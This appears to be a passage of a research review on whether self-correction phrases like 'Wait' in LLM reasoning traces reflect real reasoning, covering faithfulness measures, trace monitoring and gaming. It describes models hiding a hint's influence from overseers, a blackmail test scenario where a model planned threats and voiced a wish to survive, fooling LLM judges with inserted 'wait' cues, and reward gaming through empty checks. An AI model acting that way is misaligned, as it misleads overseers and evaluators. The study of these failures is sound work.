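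A model can learn to sound reflective without learning to reason better. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as many tokens, but it was less accurate.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that models need examples of handling errors and dead ends. Their results support the first claim more strongly than the second. Shuffling or deleting steps makes a trace incoherent, and learning to write incoherent mathematics should lower accuracy whether or not reflection helps. Training on only the written-up solutions, with every step of the trace deleted, lowered accuracy to 49.5%, well below the untrained model. A lack of reflection in the data can't fully explain the drop, because the untrained model had seen none of these traces either.

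Lippmann and Yang (2025) give surface patterns a larger role. In *Style over Substance*, they identified the structure and vocabulary typical of successful traces and studied what models gain by copying them. They report that distilled models reached comparable performance even when some of the patterns led to wrong answers. "Style" here includes how a trace is organised, so a model that copies the habit of proposing and then testing an answer has copied a procedure as well as a manner of writing. The results therefore conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than the title suggests.

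A model trained to imitate reasoning traces can also learn to write long traces without learning when the length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared 14 models and found that teacher models put more effort into problems that were harder for humans (a correlation of 0.64). Student models fine-tuned on the teachers' traces copied their length, but the correlation largely disappeared. A student might similarly learn to write "let me double-check" at about the right rate but in the wrong places.

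### More rechecks in the data, better first answers

If training on reflection teaches self-correction, models trained on more of it should get better at repairing wrong answers. Kang and colleagues tested this by varying how many rechecks the training traces contained. They took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six versions of each, cut at the first through sixth answer proposals. The original model then wrote a final answer from the cut, so no trace ended abruptly.

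The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version of the traces, using 28 million tokens each time. Longer traces use more tokens per problem, so the version cut at the first proposed answer covered 6,754 problems and the version cut at the sixth covered 3,405. With the Qwen3-8B traces, the models trained on more rechecks scored 4.05 points higher on average, despite seeing fewer problems.

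Almost all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. Changes after the first answer added only 0.3 points, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens in that part of the trace. The models used about as many tokens as before to reach a first answer, so the improvement in first answers didn't come from longer reasoning.

Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. This is plausible, because a recheck often repeats a calculation by another method, but they did not test it. If they are right, training on several separate solutions to each problem should work as well as training on one solution with several rechecks, and "Wait" would matter in the training data mainly as a marker of where one solution ends and the next begins.

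They also checked whether models learn to correct errors from examples of successful correction. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace that changed a wrong answer to a right one and another that only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets in which the share of correcting traces ranged from 0% to 100%. Across the five sets, Llama's accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%, with no trend in either. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next proposal was right stayed at 5% to 6% for Llama and about 4% for Qwen.

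Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern in two models already trained on traces. First answers improved by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of later rechecks grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. These figures again leave out corrections made before the first answer.

### Changing an answer without writing anything

Some models can revise an answer without writing a reasoning trace. A latent reasoning model does its extra computation by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a word. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters. Because its developers had trained it with varying numbers of passes, Cui and Ye could see what answer it would give after each pass.

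They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 25 different orders, and ran it for 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and another later did the same and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. On a question about what starfish are, for instance, the leading option changed from "fish" to "echinoderm".

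The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals, above the 33% expected from moving at random from a wrong option to one of the other three. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. This suggests that early passes tend to pick superficial matches, which later passes sometimes override.

Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, which is probably a relative difference. If 52% of those cases ended correctly, the others would have been right about 39% of the time, whereas a gap of 34 percentage points would put them at 18%, worse than guessing. Under either reading, the researchers compared different cases and did not experimentally prevent any reversals. Their breakdown of abandoned answers includes only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often the model gave up right answers.

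Even so, the model's changing predictions show that a reversal doesn't require "Wait" or any other written word. Ordinary reasoning models may work differently. They can build on results they have written down, which a short multiple-choice question hardly requires, so a written recheck could still help them even if its opening phrase does not.

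## Whether a trace with these phrases can be read as a record of reasoning

A reader who sees "Wait, let me double-check" in a trace may conclude that the model has just begun to doubt its work and that the check will affect the answer. Either can be true without the other. A model can be unsure of an answer, recheck it and get the same number. It can also write "Wait" out of habit and then happen to find and fix a mistake. Both conclusions bear on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, but testing them requires different experiments.

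### Scoring a single step

To measure whether a step affects the answer, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, devised the True-Thinking Score. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter takes the model's full trace, appends "The final result is" and records the answer. Call it y*.
2. For a step s, the experimenter cuts the trace right after s, appends the same cue and records the probability of y*.
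3. The experimenter shifts the numbers in s by 1, 2 or 3 to make an altered step s′, and records the probability again.
4. The experimenter also shifts the numbers in all the earlier steps, and repeats the two measurements.

Steps 2 and 3 show whether the answer needs s when the rest of the working is sound. Step 4 shows whether s can pull the model towards y* when the rest of the working is wrong. The score averages the sizes of the two effects:

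TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | intact context, s) − P(y* | intact context, s′)| + |P(y* | altered context, s) − P(y* | altered context, s′)| )

Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 102, then checks it by adding 60 and 42. With invented probabilities for the answer 102:

| Earlier working | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98% | 96% | 0.02 |
| Altered | 45% | 5% | 0.40 |

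The score is ½ (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The check barely affects the answer when the earlier working is right, but it has a large effect when that working is wrong. If the model ignored the check, both differences would be near zero, and Zhao and colleagues would call the check decorative.

Most steps score very low. On MATH problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, score 0.005 or less, as do nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B score above 0.3.

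Most low-scoring steps are calculations, but some are checks. In one example, a model calculates the side of an octagon as about 4.142 inches, which rounds to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", works out the same expression to seven decimal places and again gets 4.14. Every sentence of the recheck scores below 0.005.

The score measures the effect of a written check better than the effect of the phrase that introduces it. "Wait, let me double-check that" contains no numbers, so Zhao and colleagues delete such a step instead of altering it. They then ask for the answer immediately, before the model can write any recheck the sentence might have prompted. A phrase that affects the answer only through the text that follows it would therefore score close to zero. The low scores are evidence that models often don't use the checks they have written, but not that "Wait" fails to trigger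 useful ones.

### Making a model use its own check

A check can contain the right answer and still have no effect. Zhao and colleagues looked for a difference in activations between steps the model uses and steps it ignores. They took the average activation at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9, subtracted the average at the end of steps that scored zero, and called the result the TrueThinking direction.

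They first tested the direction on steps with planted errors that the model had been ignoring. Adding it at every token of the step made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B go wrong in 55% of cases on AMC problems, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same length. In the Llama version, the rate was only 17.6%, lower than the 24.8% from scaling up attention to the step.

They then took cases where the earlier working contained errors, a later check was correct, and the model followed the errors anyway. Steering along the direction while the model processed the check recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases at the best layer. That figure needs a comparison with random vectors, because in a related test of whether steering could make the model disregard a planted error, random vectors corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and problem set. Still, the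 results for the Qwen model suggest that whether a model uses a step depends partly on its internal state, which a reader of the text cannot see.

### Letting the model continue

Asking for an immediate answer is a poor test of a sentence that opens a new line of work. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue instead. They cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model finish it 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. From the first batch they kept only the continuations that opened with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

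D = Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time without the sentence and 90% with it, and all other continuations give the same wrong answer, then D = 0.3 · log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03. If the sentence makes no difference, D is zero.

Which sentences look important depends on the test. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it continue, planning sentences and "uncertainty management" sentences, which include backtracking, scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. A sentence announcing a new approach contains no answer, so the forced-answer test credits only the calculation that follows, even though the plan had made its result likely.

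In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts five digits of four bits each and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls steadily, even though the model writes in sentence 12 that it will recheck the 20. The share jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, which leads to 419,430 and then to 19 bits. Forced answers do not reveal the importance of sentence 13 at all. In this trace, stating an intention to recheck was not enough, and the gain came when the model switched to a different method.

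The evidence comes from only 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Bogdan and colleagues also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed on the answer. Many rechecks that confirm the answer come after that point, so backtracking sentences can have high average importance even if many checks at the end of the same traces have no effect on the answer.

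Two checks that sound alike can have very different effects. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changes the chance that a model will reach the answer it finally gave. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

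When Qwen3-1.7B responded with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 points. In correct responses, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were the most likely to do so. With reasoning mode on, an even smaller share of steps had this effect, and the most likely were calculations and expressions of uncertainty.

Du and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to find the important steps from the text alone. Of the steps that the better models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were important in responses that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in responses that ended in a right answer. Important steps may be easier to find in wrong responses because the model that wrote them often invents its answer in the last line, which is a simple cue. In right responses, the important steps are the moments of insight, and a reader can't easily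 identify them from the wording.

### Where the answer stops changing

Whether "Wait" reports a real change of mind is a matter of timing. If it does, the model's answer should be open or shifting around the word. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence p. The commitment point is the sentence i with the largest one-step rise:

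i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_(i−1)

Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma reached the commitment point after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss after 43% to 68%. Confidence then stayed high to the end of the trace.

Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences with "wait", "but", "check", "let's" or a similar word among their first three words. The proportions were about the same before and after the commitment point, and no word became more common in all three models or less common in all three. A reader therefore can't tell from an opening "Wait" whether the answer is still open. The words that follow may be more informative, since *Oops, Wait* lists "Wait, but in this case" as typical before the answer's probability jumps and "Wait, but let me double-check"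 as typical afterward.

To see whether the later text matters, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces and forced a new answer. The table gives the share of runs that kept the original answer:

| Numbers changed | Before the commitment point | After the commitment point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. When they altered the later part, the model could still see the intact earlier part, but when they altered the earlier part, they removed the later part. The later text does have some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

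The result is also partly due to how Scalena and colleagues define the commitment point, which they locate by looking back from the end of the trace. If a late "Wait" had overturned the answer, confidence in the new answer would have jumped after it, and the commitment point would probably have moved there. Successful checks therefore tend to fall before the commitment point, and checks that change nothing tend to fall after it. But the definition doesn't guarantee that so much of the trace comes after that point, or that the markers are just as common there.

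Before the commitment point, many traces passed through one or more confident guesses that the model later dropped. In gpt-oss-20b, these traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

### Doubt in the trace and doubt in the activations

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that these turns are genuine. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. Partway through a trace, a probe can estimate which answer the model favours and how strongly. Another language model marked each step where the text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation.

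They sorted 522 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by whether the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The rates per 100 steps were:

| Kind of turn | Confident throughout (215 traces) | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The abstract says that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The table supports only the weaker claim that turns are about twice as common per step in traces where the model is not confident throughout. About 41% of the traces are in the confident group, so if traces in both groups are equally long, about 24% of the turns come from traces where the model was confident throughout. The share would be lower if confident traces are shorter. A turn in the text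 therefore makes it less likely that the model was confident throughout, but this is still quite possible.

Reconsiderations did not line up reliably with particular shifts in the probe's leading answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift of 20 points as elsewhere, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA Diamond. For a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts, and changing the size of the window altered the results considerably. In one trace about Python, the model identifies the question as being about version 3, and the probe's answer changes along with the text. In another, about the term "New World Order", the probe is over 90% confident from the start, while the model works through all four options three times.

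This result may be compatible with the commitment-point study. Boppana and colleagues compared whole traces with each other, while Scalena and colleagues compared earlier and later parts of the same trace. A model could write more "Waits" on questions that leave it unsure and keep writing them at the same rate after it has settled on an answer. The samples also differ, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and those traces probably make up most of Boppana and colleagues' confident group. Scalena and colleagues counted opening words, including "but" and "let's", while Boppana and colleagues counted events that a language model judged to be turns. Neither study found that the words mark the moment when the answer changes.

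A third study, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), measured how far the text lags behind the model's internal estimate of the answer. At each step, the researchers read the probability of the right answer from the activations and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the activations and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches that the detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps where the internal estimate barely moved while deliberation continued in the text. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. The measure covers only the probability of one answer token, so it could show no change for a step that ruled out other answers or organised the remaining work.

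### Easy problems and hard ones

The difficulty of the question might explain why some traces look like a performance of reasoning and others don't. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions well before the text revealed them. On GPQA Diamond, whose science questions are much harder, predictions from the probes and from the text improved at nearly the same rate.

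Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested difficulty by intervention. They took traces that led to right answers, put an error into one step, cut off the rest and let the model continue. If it then reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as having propagated. The share of continuations in which this happened was:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
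| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the answer depends more on the trace as problems get harder for the model. The type of error differs between columns, but that explains little of the increase. When all the errors were numerical, Gemma's rate still rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. It rose much less on two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where a wrong number was often irrelevant to the problem.

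R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, resists errors at every level, and its rates don't rise steadily with difficulty. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) likewise found that reasoning models usually recover from disruptions to their traces, and identified doubt as a central means of recovery. The rise with difficulty is therefore better established for ordinary chat models than for the models that write "Wait" most.

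Jia and Mu's results also show that a trace can omit corrections. On GSM8K, Gemma recovered from 94.5% of the planted errors without mentioning them and explicitly corrected only 1.6%. This split depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that labelled the continuations. But human annotators read many of the continuations it labelled as corrections as silent recoveries, so the silent share is, if anything, too low. A reader who assumes that nothing went wrong when "Wait" is absent would miss nearly all of these recoveries.

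Harder tasks don't always give the written reasoning a larger role. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two models chains of lookups among invented names. They replaced the activations at a stated intermediate result with activations from a run where that result was a different name, then checked whether the final answer switched to the one that followed from the new name. In Qwen3-4B it did so 76.9% of the time, at a similar rate for chains of two to six lookups. In Qwen3-1.7B the rate fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six, so the smaller model's stated steps mattered less as the task got harder, the opposite of Jia and Mu's pattern.

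In the same study, when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the written name instead of the activations, Qwen3-4B's answer switched 88.2% of the time. This figure may overstate how much the original answer depended on that line, because a model can reread an altered line and continue from it.

Li and colleagues found that deliberation after the answer had settled was the most common mismatch on easy and hard problems alike. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment point depended more on the model family than on the problem set. Difficulty matters in some of these experiments, but a reader can't assume that every check on a hard problem affects the answer.

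### Why a useful check can score zero

Over 90% of reflections confirm the previous answer, and a reflection that confirms an answer doesn't change it. A low average effect therefore doesn't show that checking is useless.

The altered context in the True-Thinking Score partly answers this objection, because it tests what effect a check would have if the earlier working were wrong. But the check itself stays the same. In an ordinary trace, the model writes its check after reading the earlier working, so with different numbers it might write a different check, possibly one that repeats the mistake. The score therefore measures whether the model takes into account a correct check that is already in the trace. To find out whether the model's own checking catches errors, an experimenter has to plant errors and let the model write the check, as Tsui and Kou and colleagues did.

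Redundancy causes a related problem. If a trace contains two checks and either is enough to correct a mistake, removing just one changes nothing. Both checks then look useless, although removing both would lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH all at once, and the model kept most of its accuracy. But they deleted the steps after the model had written the whole trace, so the remaining steps could still contain results that the deleted ones had helped it reach.

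Their training experiment avoids that difficulty. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of a third, though the paper reports 66%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 76% to 87% with fewer tokens. A model can apparently learn to leave out many of these steps without losing accuracy, at least on problems it mostly solves anyway.

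Letting the model continue can also miss the effect of checks it makes out of habit. Suppose a model makes a slip in 30% of its attempts but always checks afterwards and corrects it. Its chance of a right answer is 100% from any point in the trace, so no sentence raises that chance and every check scores zero. Without the habit, accuracy would be 70%. Du and colleagues accept that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured effect, because the model would have produced something equivalent anyway.

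With reasoning mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%, while recoveries partway through did not become more common. Du and colleagues conclude that the extra problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But they estimated these likelihoods by letting the model write out a full response, including any checks. A high chance of success at the first step could equally mean that the model can rely on reasoning and checking it has yet to do.

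In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured an idea's effect by resampling repeatedly until it stayed out of the rest of the trace, then comparing outcomes with and without it. The source of an inserted sentence also mattered. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, they added sentences expressing doubt, a pause or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had almost no effect. Sentences of the same kind that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. An experiment that inserts a stock phrase may therefore underestimate the effect of the model's own doubt.

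### Reading traces to oversee a model

People and monitoring software read traces to find out whether a model is uncertain, mistaken or pursuing something it shouldn't. "Wait" is weak evidence of uncertainty. It is more common when the model is unsure, and in some models an error in the previous line makes it much more likely. But it also appears long after the model's answer has stopped changing.

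The absence of "Wait" can mislead too. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. On questions where the hint worked, "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it. This drop may accurately reflect less doubt. But an overseer who takes a lack of hesitation as a sign of sound reasoning would miss the role of the hint, which the model never mentioned in the traces they examined closely.

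Those traces also affected the answer. When Macar and colleagues copied longer and longer openings of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint, the model became steadily more likely to choose the hinted answer. The hint had biased many small choices in the trace, including whether to go back over something, but the text did not record that influence.

The content of a check is a better guide than the phrase that opens it. To count a change of strategy, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro required a cue word along with a rejected earlier idea, a switch of method or a resolved contradiction. An overseer can apply the same rule. A recheck that identifies the suspect line and ends with a different value has at least changed the written reasoning. If the recheck ends with the same value, it justifies more confidence only to the extent that this model's checks catch errors of that kind.

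A monitor looking for harmful intentions has less reason to disregard the text. In the blackmail scenarios, sentences in which the model said it wanted to survive had almost no effect on what it did, but sentences in which it planned the threat had larger effects and were harder to remove.

Jia and Mu point out that monitoring a trace can fail on both easy and hard problems, for different reasons. On easy problems, a model may ignore what it has written, so an error in the trace can raise a false alarm and a trace without errors can hide a shortcut. On hard problems, the text is more likely to determine the answer, but a wrong step can lead the model to a wrong conclusion before a monitor reacts.

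Better measurements take more compute or need more access to the model. Resampling 50 times at each step of a 300-step trace takes 15,000 continuations. Probes take little compute once trained, and Boppana and colleagues used them to stop DeepSeek-R1 early on MMLU, which cut tokens by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy. But probes need the model's activations, which outside overseers of closed models usually can't see.

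## How the phrases can be gamed

A model can write "Wait, let me double-check" in a few tokens, while the check itself can take hundreds. Anyone who rewards or trusts the phrase may therefore get it without the check. This happened by accident in earlier experiments. An instruction produced more restarts but did not make them more successful, and fine-tuning on incomplete traces produced more reasoning keywords but lower accuracy.

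Sometimes a person adds a self-correction phrase to influence whoever reads it. In other cases, training unintentionally makes a model use these phrases more or less often.

### A phrase between two answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers to a question. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that some judges favour whichever answer comes second. On one set of answer pairs, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. GPT-4o favoured the first answer, picking the better one 84% of the time when it came first and 70% when it came second.

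The researchers suspected that the DeepSeek models were treating the first answer as intermediate reasoning and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers without changing either answer. The judges shifted further towards the second answer, an effect the researchers call superficial reflection bias. They report this comparison only for DeepSeek models. One of these, DeepSeek-V3, is not a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

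Wang and colleagues also tried three remedies: a prompt that warned about specific biases, five worked examples of fair judging, and an instruction to reflect on possible bias. The largest improvements, up to 27 points, were for judges misled by false claims about what most people think. The remedies did much less to reduce the preference for later answers, the tested bias most similar to the reflection bias. On Truthy-DPO, a set of answer pairs that test factual accuracy, the instruction to reflect raised average accuracy from 74% to 78% when the better answer came second and lowered it from 70% to 69% when it came first. The worked examples lowered accuracy in both cases.

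### Fake deliberation

Much the same group then tested 17 judges, including OpenAI and Qwen models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, always put the worse answer second and inserted a short cue before it. These are the average accuracies with and without a "wait" cue:

| Judges | Preference pairs, no cue | Preference pairs, "wait" | Factual questions, no cue | Factual questions, "wait" |
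|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 73.8% | 67.0% | 86.0% | 82.3% |
| Reasoning models | 68.8% | 63.0% | 81.5% | 78.5% |

The paper concludes that reasoning models are more vulnerable, but the cue lowered their accuracy slightly less than that of ordinary models. The conclusion rests mainly on how often a judge kept its original verdict. For a "let me think" cue on history questions, the results by model were:

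| Judge | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, cue | Verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 53% | 48% | 62% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| R1-Distill 70B | 57% | 60% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 81% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 85% | 95% |
| o1-mini | 77% | 67% | 62% |
| o1 | 89% | 83% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 88% | 99% |

Each row covers only 100 questions, and the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so they would change some verdicts on a second run even without a cue. The 7B model was right 53% of the time with two options, which is barely better than guessing, and a judge that guesses will often change its verdict. o1-mini changed 38 verdicts and had a net loss of 10 right ones, so about 24 went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. The figures for o1 can't both be correct, because a judge that changes 4% of its verdicts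 can't lose 6 points of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also added longer texts after both answers, arguing for the wrong one. Without any added text, reasoning models acting as judges averaged 63% accuracy on Truthy-DPO. A fake multi-step argument lowered this to 60%, and a fake change of mind "after further reflection" lowered it to 53%. One sentence claiming that experts or most people favoured the wrong answer lowered it most, to 44%.

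Warning prompts raised reasoning models' scores on chemistry questions from 77% to 86% with the "wait" cue present. These models had scored only 76% with no cue, so the prompts probably improved their judging generally and didn't just cancel the cue's effect.

On Truthy-DPO, the prompts had little effect on scores. The paper reports that an instruction to reflect lowered reasoning models' average score by up to 8 points, but o1-mini accounts for the entire drop, falling from 99% to 20%. The other nine reasoning models averaged about 65% both with and without the instruction.

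### Training a judge to ignore the phrase

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured the reflection bias alongside 11 others. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who inserted false admissions of error.) For this bias they took 500 answer pairs, put the better answer first and inserted the same "wait, wait, wait" phrase before the second. Their measure counts only verdicts that the judge originally got right:

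sensitivity = (right without the phrase and wrong with it) / (right without the phrase)

| Judge | Right verdicts lost with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7% |
| o4-mini | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% |

Four models fine-tuned specifically for judging lost between 9.7% and 19.2%.

These figures somewhat overstate the bias because the formula leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 changes for the worse and 291 for the better, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. The experiment also had no neutral phrase for comparison, so any interruption between the answers could have caused some of the effect. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is too large to dismiss as noise, but the smaller results are harder to interpret.

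Scoring each answer separately, as many reward models do, avoids this form of the bias because the model's input never includes a phrase placed between two answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore did not test reward models for it. A reward model could still favour reflective wording inside an answer.

They also trained judges to resist the biases. They added misleading features to pairs of answers where the better one was known, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a few verdicts with explanations and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Averaged over all 12 biases, the share of correct verdicts lost to bias fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading pairs reduced it only to 20.7%.

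The trained judge may have learned to count the misleading features as evidence against an answer instead of ignoring them, because in its training data they always favoured the worse answer. Its accuracy was 72.1% on ordinary pairs and 77.4% on pairs with misleading features, but a judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. If so, the judge would be biased in the opposite direction. Putting the phrase before a second answer that really is better would test this.

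The newest judge in these three studies is GPT-5, from August 2025. With the "wait" cue, it chose correctly on 83% of the chemistry questions, and on 98% when it was also told to reflect. Zhou and colleagues found that larger judges were less sensitive to the biases after training, which is some reason to expect newer models to do better. However, these results don't show how judges from late 2026 behave.

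### Rewarding the phrase during training

If a training reward depends on self-correction phrases, a model can learn to produce empty ones without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for each self-correction phrase. A right solution with two useful checks earns 1.2, but a wrong solution that repeats "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, that's right" 20 times earns 2.0, so reinforcement learning would favour the wrong solution.

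Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, used a more careful version of counting. They wanted R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to write shorter solutions, but rewarding short ones made it stop reflecting on easy problems. They therefore added a penalty for solutions with very few uses of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but":

R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of these marker words per token, with closely spaced ones counted once, and D₀.₂ is the density that 20% of solutions in the training data fall below. If D₀.₂ is one marker per 300 tokens, a solution with one per 600 gets −0.5 and a solution with none gets −1. Any solution at or above D₀.₂ gets 0, so adding more markers does not raise the score.

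| Training | Average accuracy, five sets | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per marker, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 91.7% | 105 |
| Length reward | 76.9% | 86.0% | 814 |
| Revised length reward and reflection penalty | 82.1% | 92.7% | 142 |

The result in the last row can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because Deng and colleagues also stopped rewarding short wrong answers. The solutions were also longer than under the original length reward. Although the cap keeps a model from increasing its reward indefinitely by adding markers, one empty "but" can still lift a short solution over the threshold.

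Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, tried to reward only reflection that helps. They trained models mainly on creative writing, where there is no single right answer to check, but each prompt came with a reference response. After every step of the trace, they measured how probable the model found that reference. A step counts as productive if it contains a marker and makes the reference more probable than it was before the step. With n productive steps, the reflection reward is

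R = tanh(n / 2)

The first productive step is worth 0.46 and the fifth only 0.02, which discourages long strings of checks. The table applies the three rules to invented solutions of 600 tokens, with REA-RL's threshold again at one marker per 300 tokens:

| Invented solution | Plain count | REA-RL penalty | OPERA reflection reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks, one productive | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 |
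| 20 empty checks, none productive | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No markers | 0 | −1 | 0 |

OPERA's rule looks best here, but it counts any increase in probability, however small, and subtracts nothing for decreases. An empty check will sometimes raise the probability slightly by chance. If two of the 20 empty checks did so, that solution would receive 0.76, more than the one with a useful check. The rule can also reward a step that makes ordinary progress on the task and happens to include the word "but".

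The full method has a second component, which measures how probable the reference is after each complete response and compares the result across responses to the same prompt. Empty checks shouldn't help much there, but this component makes up only 30% of the total reward. Both components assume that text closer to the reference is better, which is questionable for fiction.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reflection reward alone, and it scored 68.6 on a creative writing test, compared with 71.9 before reinforcement learning and 72.9 with the full method. They suspect that the model learned to overthink to earn the reward. This is the closest either paper comes to documenting gaming, but the evidence is weak because the reported spread of the 68.6 score is about 3.5 points and Jiang and colleagues did not count empty checks.

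### Changes nobody intended
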